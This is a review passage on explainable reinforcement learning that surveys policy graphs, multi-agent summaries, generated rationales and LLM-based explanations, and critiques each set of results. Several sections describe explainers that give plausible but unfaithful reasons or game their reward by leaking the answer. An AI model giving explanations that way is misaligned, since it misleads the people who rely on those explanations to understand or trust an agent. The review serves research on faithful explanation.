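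CAPS groups the states first, then labels each group with the predicates that are true of more than a set share of its states. Hayes and Shah's method required phrases to hold for every state in a group, and it produced no text for one group in cart-pole. CAPS described that group as having the pole standing up and the cart on the left or in the middle, moving left or right. This is more informative than no text, but it excludes few situations.

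The user also marks sets of predicates that cannot be true together, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly", and CAPS joins these with "or". It joins other predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the group, and with "or" if not. The correlation is undefined when one of the predicates is true of every state in the group, which is when "and" is most clearly right, so a program needs a separate rule for that case. The labels also leave out proportions. If a car is at the bottom of the valley in 60% of a group's states and on the left slope in the rest, a 50% threshold gives the label "at the bottom", which is false for 40% of the states.

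McCalmon and colleagues built CAPS graphs for blackjack, a grid game with a cliff, cart-pole, lunar lander and mountain car. The mountain-car graph shows a strategy few newcomers would guess, in which the car rocks back and forth at the bottom, stops accelerating once high on the left slope, and lets its momentum carry it up the right side. Over about 2,000 steps in each game, the actions in the CAPS graphs matched the agent's about as often as those in two older kinds of graph, or more often, except in one grid game.

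In the user study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a still picture from mountain car. They had to pick the node that matched the picture and then, once shown the correct node, pick the agent's next action. One group had no graph, and the others had a graph made by CAPS, by Topin and Veloso's method, or by a 2016 method from Zahavy and others that labels nodes with images.

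| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and others | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Across all participants, the result was 70% against 16%. The figures in the paper's abstract, 80% against 10%, cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest.

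The difference is still large, but it doesn't show which part of CAPS helped. Neither of the other graphs had labels in words, so the benefit could come from the labels, the grouping or both. The car has only three actions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The group without a graph scored 3%, which suggests that the three hand-picked pictures showed moments when common sense gives the wrong answer. A graph helps most at such moments, so a random sample of pictures would probably have shown a smaller gain.

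### Steps remaining and chances of failure

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same grouping and wording but adds to each node the expected number of steps to the end of the task and the probability of failing. For a mountain car high on the left slope and moving left slowly, the graph shows that the agent never accelerates, is expected to need another 47 steps and has a 0% chance of failing.

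The system also uses these numbers to answer "what if" questions. It picks out critical nodes, forces the agent to take a different action there, and lets the policy carry on. A user who asks why the agent didn't accelerate can see whether accelerating would have taken more steps or made failure more likely. This form of counterfactual simulation shows what the alternative action leads to, but not what in the situation caused the agent to choose as it did.

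For agents that choose their actions partly at random, the critical nodes are the 10% where the agent's choice is least random. This measures how consistent the choice is, and an agent can choose consistently even when the choice makes no difference. The failure probabilities come from a small neural network trained on around 100,000 samples, far more than the 500 steps used to build the graph. In blackjack, where a good player often loses by chance, every node had some probability of failure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this probability was not very clear.

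The games this time were blackjack, mountain car, taxi and two grid games. In a new user study, students at Wake Forest University rated their confidence in understanding an agent from 0 to 3, studied its graph, asked up to three "what if" questions and rated their confidence again. In mountain car, confidence rose for 21 of 44 students (47.7%) and fell for 8. In a grid game, it rose for 15 of 51 (29.4%) and fell for 10. The paper's abstract reports that confidence rose for 68.2% of students, but neither table supports that figure.

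Many students started at the top of the confidence scale, so their ratings could not rise. Among the others, confidence rose for 21 of 28 in mountain car and 15 of 20 in the grid game, or three quarters in both. The study had no comparison group without the graph or the "what if" questions, so familiarity with the game may explain part of the rise. The students also answered questions about the agent's next action with 96% to 98% accuracy, but they had the graph in front of them, so this mostly shows that they could read it.

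### How many groups, and which

Liu and colleagues plotted both kinds of error against the number of nodes. More nodes reduced the value error and made the agent's action in each node more predictable, but with diminishing returns. CAPS picks the size beyond which the improvement is too small to justify a larger graph. Participants in the Mechanical Turk study also did best with the graph of that size.

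Merging too many states into one node can make an agent look erratic. Suppose a robot in a corridor always recharges when its battery is low and never otherwise, and the battery is low half the time. A single node for the corridor would show the robot recharging 50% of the time. Splitting the node by battery level would show that the robot follows a deterministic rule. A reader cannot tell from a percentage on an arrow whether it reflects chance in the agent, chance in the environment or a distinction missing from the graph.

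Choosing the number of groups is one problem. Another is that an agent may behave differently in states that look similar. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies the related task of sorting whole trajectories by the policy that produced them, warns that standard clustering often picks up the structure of the environment or the task instead. A graph of a delivery robot's behaviour might then have a node for each room, even if the robot behaves the same way in all of them. There may also be several equally valid ways to sort the same trajectories.

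The predicates can instead define the groups. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy graph of this kind by Domènech i Vila and others, in which each state is a logical formula. Unlike the labels in CAPS, its labels are exactly true of every state in the node, but a missing predicate makes both the graph and its wording worse.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) gives a way to compare groupings. A person lists desires, which are outcomes the agent may be pursuing, and the method attributes an intention to the agent wherever the graph gives one of those outcomes a probability that reaches a set threshold. In the four-node graph, the robot at the depot has a 100% chance of delivering its parcel and a 27% chance of charging on the way. With a threshold of 50%, the method would attribute to it an intention to deliver but not an intention to charge. The method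 then plots how often it can attribute an intention against how reliable those attributions are, so a designer can pick the grouping with the better balance. If no threshold gives decent results on both, either the agent was poorly trained or it is pursuing an outcome that isn't on the list.

*Behavior Graphs* (2026), the most recent version of the method, groups stretches of behaviour instead of single states. It takes recordings of robots, either running a trained policy or following a human demonstration, and converts each state and action into a list of numbers. It averages these lists over short windows of time, sorts the windows into a fixed number of behaviour modes and merges all the runs into one graph that leads from a start node to success or failure. Fixing the number of modes keeps the graph small however many runs go into it. The paper also considers prefix trees, which give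 each order of events its own branch. A prefix tree would separate the robot that charged before entering the corridor from the one that didn't, but it grows with every new order that appears.

### Teams of agents

For a team, each node describes all the agents at once, so the number of possible nodes multiplies with each added agent. Six predicates give one robot 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, so three robots have 64³ = 262,144. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues kept the graph manageable by including only the joint states that a trained team reached. In a search-and-rescue game with three robots and six predicates, the graph had 63 such states.

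Even 63 nodes and 577 arrows are too many to read, so the system summarises only the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. It gives each arrow a length of −log p, where p is the arrow's frequency, and finds the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is also the most probable. In the four-node graph, this path runs from the depot through the corridor to delivery, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.91 ≈ 0.73.

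The system then goes along the path and notes each time an agent receives a reward for finishing a task. Agents rewarded for the same task at the same step count as having cooperated. The result is a chart with a row for each agent and a column for each stage:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | rescue victim | – | fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | remove obstacle | – |
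| Ground robot 2 | rescue victim | remove obstacle | – |

In words, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots clear the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire.

Boggess and colleagues tried this in search and rescue, a simulated warehouse where robots deliver items, and a foraging game where agents partly cooperate and partly compete to collect food. The system produced every chart in under a second.

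| Environment | Agents | Joint states reached | Arrows | States on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 | 8 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 | 23 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 | 24 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 387 | 5 |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Foraging | 4 | 15 | 355 | 5 |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | 5,841 | 13 |

The larger graphs have very little data behind each arrow. The researchers ran each team for at most 10,000 steps, so the arrows in the four-robot search-and-rescue graph average at most about two observations each.

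Sparse data can distort the most probable path. A state that the team visited only once has a single outgoing arrow with a frequency of 100%, so following that arrow does not lower the route's probability. Suppose the team's usual route has 22 moves, each with a frequency of 80%. Its probability is 0.8²², or about 0.007. If one of the team's 50 trips went through states it never visited otherwise, that route would have a probability of 0.02, and the algorithm would present it as typical behaviour. The chart does not show the probability, which might have alerted the reader.

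The same graph can be used to answer the "when", "why not" and "what" questions from the previous section. For "what" questions, the newer system uses the frequencies to give only the most frequent relevant action. For example, when the question is what the drone does when it detects a victim, the newer system answers that it rescues the victim, while a direct adaptation of the 2017 method lists everything the drone ever did, which was to rescue the victim, move or wait. For "when" questions, the direct adaptation timed out after an hour in the largest cases, while the newer system took under four seconds even with 19 robots.

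Boggess and colleagues tested the chart and the answers with 116 people recruited through university mailing lists. With the chart, people answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions about the team correctly, compared with 0.9 with an animation of the same path. With the new answers to queries, they averaged 5.2 correct out of 6, compared with 2.3 with the direct adaptation.

The chart and the animation had the same content, so this comparison is better evidence for the format than the CAPS study. But people rated the chart significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. One sample question was which robots were required to remove an obstacle. A chart of a single path shows which robots removed it on that path, but not whether others could have.

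### Questions about the order of events

A person who sees such a chart may wonder why the team doesn't do things in another order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, built a system for these questions. The user proposes a sequence of tasks and who should do them, and the system turns it into a logical formula:

P>0 [ ◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ ◇ …)) ].

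The symbol ◇ means "eventually", so the formula is true if there is any chance that τ₁ happens, then τ₂, and so on. A model checker, a program that searches a graph exhaustively, looks for a path that satisfies it.

If no path contains the requested sequence, the log may be too short. The system restarts the team from states that already fit the beginning of the request, trying the least explored ones first, and adds the resulting behaviour to the graph. It explains why the sequence is missing only if this search also fails to find it. To do so, it finds the first task that fails and works out the shortest condition that separates the states where the team completes that task from the other states. It then changes the request to meet that condition and checks again.

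In one example, the user wants robots I and II to remove an obstacle, then robot I to rescue a victim, and then robots II and III to fight a fire. The system first explains that "fighting the fire must be completed before removing the obstacle". After moving the firefighting task to the front of the plan, it also finds that "Robot I needs Robot III to help rescue the victim". The team can carry out the corrected plan.

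"Must" and "needs" are strong words for this evidence. The experiments used ten extra runs of up to 50 steps each, so they could miss a rare sequence. More importantly, the graph covers only what this team does. If the robots could clear the obstacle first but learned in training to start with the fire, the explanation would be the same, and a user might mistake a habit for a physical limit. The smaller risk with a positive answer is that its path may join the start of one run to the end of another, since the node for "fire and obstacle done" is the same whichever came first. Boggess and colleagues present a proof that a positive answer is always right, but this seems to require that the order of those tasks doesn't affect the team's later behaviour.

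The system handled up to nine agents in the three earlier environments and a fourth, a game in which some agents stand on pressure plates to open doors for others. It confirmed possible sequences in under 25 seconds and took up to about two minutes to explain impossible ones.

In one study, 88 participants saw a plan that worked, a plan that failed and an explanation of the failure, and then judged whether a third plan would work. They got an average of 3.1 out of 4 right with explanations from the paper's method, compared with 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. The comparison was weak because the adapted method explained only the first failure in a plan and sometimes missed the need for cooperation. In the paper's example, participants could not have found the right answer from the adapted method's explanation.

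### Teams without a shared view

Recording a joint state requires seeing the whole team at once. In many teams, each robot acts on what it sees nearby and there is no common clock, so nobody can tell whether one robot finished its task before another finished a different one. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) replaces the graph of joint states with a Hasse diagram, which has a node for each task and an arrow between tasks only where their order is known.

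The algorithm takes each robot's list of completed tasks in turn. If a task already has a node in the graph, the algorithm adds the robot's name to that node; otherwise it creates one. It then draws an arrow from the robot's previous task to this one and, at the end, deletes arrows that others make redundant. Suppose robot 1 fights a fire and then helps rescue a victim, and robot 2 clears an obstacle and then helps with the same rescue. The graph has arrows from the fire and the obstacle to the rescue, but none between the fire and the obstacle. The summary is that the two robots rescue the victim together after dealing with the fire and the obstacle in an unknown order.

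Answers to questions express this uncertainty by using "must" for tasks whose order is known and "may" for the rest, as in "task B may need to be completed". If the order is mostly unknown, the answer contains little definite information. For example, in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answer to a "when" question were uncertain.

The diagrams are small. For nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram has 8 nodes, compared with 534 when each robot had its own CAPS-style graph. But each diagram covers only one episode, while the 534 nodes cover 100. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so no diagram represents more than 1% of the team's behaviour.

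For a study with 20 people, the researchers converted the diagrams into a table of who did what and a list of rules about order. They showed the three most common plans with their frequencies, which the 2022 chart had lacked. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 for the side-by-side graphs. In a separate study with 21 people, participants made significantly more correct predictions from answers containing "may" than from answers that listed only conditions that were certain, and they took no longer.

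## Training a model to give reasons for an agent's moves

The systems described so far build sentences from counts and ready-made phrases. A neural network trained to write explanations can generate its own wording and give a reason for each move as it happens, such as "I moved right to be more centered". Most of its explanations are therefore local, meaning that each covers one decision. How reliable these reasons are depends on the signal used to train the network. Researchers have tried three signals: resemblance to what people say, a match with a human concept, and whether a reader can work out the agent's move from the text.

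### Remarks from people playing Frogger

In the arcade game Frogger, the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river by jumping between floating logs. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a network to explain a program's moves in this game as if a person had made them. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, which gave 225 moves paired with remarks. They used these pairs to write a grammar that generates similar sentences for any situation and move, and trained the network on its output.

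The network was an encoder-decoder, a type then common in machine translation. One half read the map before and after the move as a string of symbols, and the other half wrote a sentence. On situations held back from training, the sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule was right 17% to 20% of the time. The network had clearly learned the grammar, but the grammar came from people's remarks and contained nothing about how the program chooses its moves.

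*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grammar with real speech. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after each move, and recorded and transcribed their spoken explanation. They could correct each transcript immediately, and again at the end while watching a replay. This produced more than 2,000 pairs.

The researchers trained two versions of the network. The focused-view version receives only the seven-by-seven patch of squares around the frog, which is all the game-playing agent needs. The complete-view version receives the whole board, but the researchers blanked a fifth of the squares at random during training to keep it from learning coincidental patterns. For the same move to the right, the focused version produces a remark about cars to the left and ahead, while the complete version produces the remark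 about being more centered and adds that this leaves more time to react. The complete version's remarks are longer and sometimes garbled. In one, the frog will jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen", where "law" is presumably the speech software's mishearing of "log".

In the first user study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three remarks. One came from the network, one was a random remark from the players, and one was the human remark that three researchers had agreed was best. Half the participants saw focused-view remarks and half saw complete-view ones. They rated each remark on whether it gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions scored well above the random remarks and below the best human ones. In a second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly:

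| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

Many participants liked the extra detail and the impression of planning ahead. But the videos showed moves by human players, not by the trained agent. Participants were judging remarks that imitated human explanations of human moves, and a human reason may well be correct for such moves. The studies therefore did not test whether the remarks fit the agent.

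### Reasons the agent never had

The network generates what a person would have said after making the move. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and picks the move with the highest Q-value, so it has no concept of being "centered". One reason the 2017 paper gives for choosing Frogger is that such algorithms do not learn to play it as people do.

This matters for the two remarks about moving right because they imply different behavior on an empty road. An agent that moved right to avoid the cars might well stay put there, while one that moved to be more centered should still move right. Rerunning the moment without the cars would help decide between the two explanations, but neither Frogger paper reports such a test.

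The preference for the complete view makes the problem worse. According to Ehsan and Riedl's *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), the complete view was meant to use information the agent does not consider. A log outside the agent's window cannot have influenced its choice, yet about three quarters of participants preferred explanations that could mention one. One of them wanted such explanations from a faulty robot because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But the reasoning would come from the network that wrote the explanation, so correcting it would not change the agent.

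Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, which need not reveal how the agent decided, and they recommend adding other methods where accuracy matters. They defend this approach by noting that people often lack access to the causes of their own actions and offer plausible reasons instead, which listeners still find useful. Even an invented reason often helps a listener predict what a person will do because people resemble each other, but an agent trained on reward may have very different habits from the people whose remarks the network learned from.

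Such text can still be useful during a game, since it can be generated fast enough to keep up with play and can draw a newcomer's attention to a gap in the traffic or an approaching log. It would suit a game character or a companion robot, which is partly meant to be relatable. It might also help teach a task. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) took a step toward testing this by measuring whether people performed better after reading rationales, instead of asking how well they thought they understood them. But such text is a poor basis for finding a fault or deciding whether to trust an agent.

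Favourable ratings do not change that. In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots that moved identically. One gave the network's remarks, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave remarks, and one participant felt able to "get into" its mind. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a later study with similar robots, in which people took unlabelled numbers as a sign of intelligence even though they could not tell what the numbers meant. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) found that a robot that explained its moves in a board game seemed livelier and more human-like than one that only announced them, but not more competent.

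### Matching moves to concepts

A stricter approach limits the text to statements that someone can check against the move. In *State2Explanation* (2023), Das, Chernova and Kim build every explanation out of concepts, which must make sense in terms of the task, bear on the goal and apply to many situations. "King safety" qualifies as a concept in chess, but "Knight in A4" fails because it leaves out how the knight's position matters, and "higher Q-value" fails because it means nothing to a chess player. Many of the predicates in earlier systems, such as "the battery is low", would also fail because they state a fact without relating it to the goal.

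The test games were lunar lander and Connect 4, in which two players drop tokens into a grid and try to line up four. Hand-written rules attached concepts, such as blocking the opponent's win, to millions of examples from expert agents. Each combination of concepts has one fixed sentence. A network then learns to turn both moves and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a move ends up close to the sentence that belongs to it. For a move s and a sentence e, training minimises

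(‖s − e‖ − y)²,

where ‖s − e‖ is the distance between the two lists, and y is 0 if they belong together and 1 if not. At a distance of 0.3, a matching pair costs 0.09 and a mismatched pair costs 0.49, so training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. To explain a new move, the system picks the nearest sentence. It cannot invent a statement, but it can choose the wrong one, which happened about 14% of the time in Connect 4 and almost never in lunar lander.

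The same network can help to train an agent. The agent receives an extra reward, of a size the researchers set, whenever the nearest sentence contains a concept. In Connect 4, this agent reached a similar win rate to one without the extra rewards in about 200,000 fewer training steps. In lunar lander, it did about as well as an agent trained on the game's usual reward, from which the researchers had taken the concepts. However, the hand-written rules can give the same rewards without the network, and they worked about equally well in Connect 4. The network would be more useful in a game where people can recognise concepts but can't write rules for them.

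To test whether the explanations helped users, Das and colleagues had people play three scored games, watch or play against an expert agent with one type of explanation, and then play three more. For Connect 4, they split 75 people among five conditions: no explanation, the agent's move, the move with its value, concepts chosen by the network, and concepts chosen by the rules. The network's concepts improved people's scores significantly more than any of the first three conditions, and about as much as the rules' concepts.

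Lunar lander was harder because the agent acts many times a second and nearly every action involves several concepts. The researchers therefore shortened the text in two ways. One keeps only the concepts that matter at that moment, such as tilt when the craft has to straighten up. The other merges repeated steps, turning several near-identical sentences into one instruction to alternate the left and right engines for four steps. Among 105 people in seven conditions, only those who received explanations shortened in both ways improved significantly more than people who received none. They also improved more than people who received the full concept explanations.

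The study tested how well people learned to play and did not ask them to predict what the agent would do. Its scoring may also favour people who learned the concepts. A participant's score was the average reward per move under the function used to train the agents, which in Connect 4 includes points for the concepts themselves, so someone who had learned to block threats could score higher without winning more often.

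The rules that generate the sentences use only the board and the move, so a player who blocked a win by accident would get the same explanation as one who did so on purpose. The explanation is at least true of the move, whereas the Frogger network's explanations may not be. An agent trained with the extra rewards has also earned points for doing what the sentence describes. This gives some support to the stated reason, but does not establish why the agent made any particular move.

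### Rewarding text that reveals the move

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, base the training signal on what the agent did. Their main game is a StarCraft battle in which several units fight a group of enemies. The method has five steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads four consecutive steps from the log of one unit, with the last action removed. It writes a passage about what the unit will do and why.
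2. A second language model, the judge, reads the same log and the passage, and gives a probability for each possible action, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy.
3. Each sentence earns the change it causes in the probability of the true action.
4. The passage earns a further point if the predicted action is the true one.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the explainer to write passages that earn more.

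For sentence k, the reward in step 3 is

r_k = p(true action | first k sentences) − p(true action | first k − 1 sentences).

Suppose the judge gives the true action a probability of 10% before reading the passage, then 15%, 45% and 40% after the first, second and third sentences. The sentences' rewards are 0.05, 0.30 and −0.05, so the second gets most of the credit and the third gets a small penalty.

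Before this training starts, the explainer learns to imitate passages by OpenAI's o1-mini, which knew the true action and had to justify it. This is much the same exercise as in Frogger, with a language model in place of the human player. When the researchers left out this imitation step, the share of StarCraft actions that a reader could infer fell from 76% to 46%.

A single judge's score can be wrong, and readers differ in what they take from a passage. The researchers therefore use three judges and train a flow-matching model on their scores. Models of this kind, which also generate images, turn random noise into a realistic sample. Here the sample is a list of scores, one for each possible action. Training takes a random list z₀ and a judge's list z₁, and mixes them into

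z_t = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀, with t between 0 and 1.

The model takes this mixture, the log and the passage, and learns to predict z₁ − z₀, the direction from noise to scores. For example, if there are two possible actions, with z₀ = (0.2, −0.1) and z₁ = (0.7, 0.3), the direction is (0.5, 0.4). To score a new passage, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the directions it predicts. Different starting noise gives different scores, and the explainer's reward uses the average score for the true action.

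After the averaging, the explainer receives one number again, so the gain has to come from that number being more accurate. Some evidence suggests that it is. In one battle, the true action was to attack enemy 0, and the passage pointed to it, but a judge gave it a probability of only 11% and rated enemy 2 higher. The flow model gave enemy 0 the highest score, 33%. Overall, the flow model identified the true action for about 80% of the good passages that the judge had misread, but for only about 5% of the misleading passages. However, o1-mini assigned the labels "good" and "misleading", so both percentages depend on a model's judgment.

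The paper also offers a proof that the flow model can bring the reward closer to human judgement if the judges' errors follow a bell curve and their size is roughly known. One step of the proof treats the distance between the judges' scores and human scores as zero, but the paper's next result puts it at √|A| × σ_r, where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ_r is the size of the errors. With that distance included, the guarantee is no better than the one without the flow model, so the support for using the flow model comes from the experiments.

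In those experiments, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, predicted the hidden decision from each passage. The other tasks were math word problems and exam questions in medicine, law, accounting and psychology.

| Explainer | StarCraft | Exam questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, prompted without training | 45.5% | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Imitation of o1-mini's passages only | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
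| Rewards directly from the judges | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| ReFT, a rival training method | 72.2% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rewards from the flow model | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |

The flow model improves on direct rewards in all three tasks, by 12.4 percentage points in StarCraft. The trained explainer has only eight billion parameters and o3-mini is an older model, so the first row is weak evidence of what prompting can do now.

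Of these tasks, only StarCraft involves explaining a trained game-playing agent. In the quizzes, the "decision" is the correct answer, so a good explanation is a good solution to the question. A fourth task measured how often simulated household robots completed their jobs. The model had to break each job into actions, which is closer to planning than to explaining a past decision. The flow-trained model succeeded 70.2% of the time and o3-mini 67.7%, but the test set was only 30% of 59 jobs, so the difference is less than one job.

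The test with people used only the mathematics problems. Forty-five participants read explanations for three problems each and picked the answer each explanation led to. They were right 89.2% of the time with the new method, compared with 63.5% for ReFT and 59.1% for DPO, another training method. About 60% found the new explanations the most logical, and the same share found them the easiest to read. These results are good evidence that the method produces clear worked solutions, but they don't show whether the StarCraft passages would help a person understand the agent.

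### One agent under three signals

The second agent in the key-and-door room, which fetches the key even when the door is open, shows how the signals differ. A network trained on human talk would have few examples of remarks about this move, because people would seldom make it, and might well produce "I need the key to open the door". In a concept system, a rule for "fetches a key it needs" wouldn't apply, so the system would return no concept, which would at least suggest that the move was unusual.

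An explainer rewarded when a reader correctly infers the agent's action would learn from the logs that the agent goes for the key. It could then earn full reward by writing "The agent always fetches the key first", which is faithful, or "The agent needs the key, so it will fetch it next", which leads the reader to predict the same action for a false reason.

Rewarding inference still has one advantage over the other two signals, because an explainer trained to reveal the move has to learn the habits of one particular agent. It loses reward when it describes what a different agent would do. Under the other two signals, any two agents that make the same move in the same position get the same explanation.

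Explanations that resemble human text more closely are also not necessarily more useful to a reader. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied language models that answer questions and explain their answers. It found no correlation between BLEU, a standard measure of the overlap between generated and human text, and how much an explanation helped a reader predict the model's answer.

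### Giving the move away

An explainer that is rewarded when the reader identifies the true action can earn that reward by simply naming the action. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding the action from the explainer. But the explainer can still guess the action and name it, and the reward doesn't discourage this. One of the paper's improved StarCraft passages includes the words "the ally opts to move NORTH", which was the hidden action. An improved solution to a problem about the price of pet food ends with the correct price.

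To see how much this mattered, the researchers blanked out the decision wherever a passage stated it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.4% to 74.3% in StarCraft and from 80.4% to 76.8% in mathematics, so the scores do not depend mainly on the name of the action. However, a blanked passage can still contain clues. If it compares the hidden direction with east, for example, the reader can rule out east. The published comparisons also don't test GPT-4o on the log without any passage, so it is impossible to tell how much the explanations contributed to the 74.3%.

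Hiding the action also has a drawback, because the explainer then describes what it expects the agent to do. For about a quarter of the StarCraft actions, GPT-4o could not identify the agent's actual move from the explanation. These actions probably include the surprising moves that a user would most want explained.

Hase and colleagues offer a way to measure the shortcut. They count an explanation as leaking if a reader can find the answer from it without seeing the question. They then calculate how much explanations improve the reader's accuracy over the question alone, separately for those that leak and those that don't, and average the two results with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other ten lower it from 70% to 50%. Overall accuracy with explanations is 95%, but the adjusted score is (20 − 20)/2 = 0. One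 real system let the reader predict 93.7% of answers but had an adjusted score of −15.8 points, because its explanations tended to mislead when they did not leak.

Explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so leaking is not a fault in itself. But it distorts human ratings, since the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away. The researchers also tried a training penalty for explanations that reveal the answer on their own. In one case this cut leaking from 86% to 75%, but only one of the four adjusted scores changed significantly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still avoids free text in its prediction tests because of this problem and uses only explanations that point to parts of the input.

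Asking the reader about a different case makes the shortcut much less useful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the reader sees a language model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives a similar task to people and language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares predictions made with and without the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes using this kind of prediction as a training signal, scoring an explanation by how well it helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

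All four deal with language models explaining their own answers, but the idea also applies to agents if someone can change the situation and run the agent again. For the floor-following agent in the T-maze, the sentence "The agent goes to the pill" would get nearly full reward on ordinary runs, but not on reruns with the pill moved.

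## Giving a language model the decision path of a search-and-rescue agent

A large language model can explain an agent's moves without being trained on them if its prompt describes how the agent decides. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) took this description from a decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices. A simpler, more readable copy of this kind is called a surrogate model. Decision trees are the most common surrogates in explainable reinforcement learning, with 17 examples in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's GPT-4 then turned part of the tree into an explanation. It needed only three worked examples in its prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues had to train their explainer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues ran larger experiments in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and again in 2025.

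### The rescue task

The two agents, an engineer and a medic, work in a simulated disaster area of 20 rooms arranged in a grid. The engineer can clear rubble and the medic can rescue victims, some of whom stay hidden until the engineer clears the rubble on top of them. On each turn, an agent either moves to a neighbouring room or does its job. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but the two remember and share everything they find.

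The researchers wrote rules for three behaviours:

- Explore-first agents visit every room before they go back to clear rubble or rescue victims.
- Rescue-first agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them.
- Fixed-route agents ignore both and follow a set pattern of moves.

The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so they knew the true reason for every move and could mark an explanation right or wrong, which nobody could do with the remarks about Frogger. But a decision tree can probably copy simple rules more easily than a neural network, so the method may work less well on the trained agents it is meant to explain.

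### From a move to an explanation

The first step is to train the tree, once per agent. The later versions use DAgger, which trains the tree on the agent's moves, runs the tree, queries the agent for the move it would have made in each state the tree reached, and adds those moves to the training data. Without this, the training data would leave out states that only the tree's own mistakes lead to. The researchers describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also needs to query the agent, which a log does not allow.

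The second step runs the current state through the tree. Each fork tests one fact about the state, and the tests between the top of the tree and the action at the bottom make up the decision path. In one of the researchers' examples, an engineer in room (0, 2) moves east to room (1, 2). The first number counts rooms from the west and the second from the north. The path for this move has 32 conditions. Thirteen are about rooms the engineer is not in, and five are about rooms the medic is not in. Eleven are about rubble, of which nine are for rooms without any and two are for rooms that have some, (2, 2) and (3, 4).

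The third step is to build the prompt. A template turns each condition into a short sentence, and the prompt combines these sentences with the move to explain, a description of the task, a note on how to read the path and the three worked examples. The description corrects some of GPT-4's assumptions, such as the assumption that rubble blocks movement. The note says that the conditions are directly related to why the agent chose its action, and that the agent may not be choosing well.

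In a worked example for GPT-4 to imitate, a human expert explained that the engineer is moving east to get closer to the rubble in room (2, 2) and seems to be looking mainly for rubble to clear. The explanation is readable because it reduces 32 conditions to one, but the choice of room is a guess, because moving east also brings the engineer closer to the rubble in room (3, 4).

GPT-4's own explanations follow the same pattern. When a medic moved east to room (3, 3), GPT-4 wrote that room (3, 4) was still unexplored and that the medic seemed to be prioritising exploration.

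### How often the explanations were right

To find out what the path contributed, Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 two other kinds of input. One replaced the path with a few sample moves by the same agent, each with the state in which it occurred. The other contained only the current state.

They tested three kinds of moment: "distant", where the agent's goal was more than one step away; "near", where the current move could reach the goal; and ambiguous, where explore-first and rescue-first agents would make the same move now but different moves next. An expert checked whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy. GPT-4 then had to predict the agent's next move from its own explanation, so restating the move it had just explained didn't help. Each figure for the first two behaviours comes from 20 explanations.

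| Behaviour and moment | Strategy right: path | Sample moves | State only | Next move right: path | Sample moves | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue-first, distant | 70% | 75% | 25% | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue-first, near | 100% | 75% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 65% |
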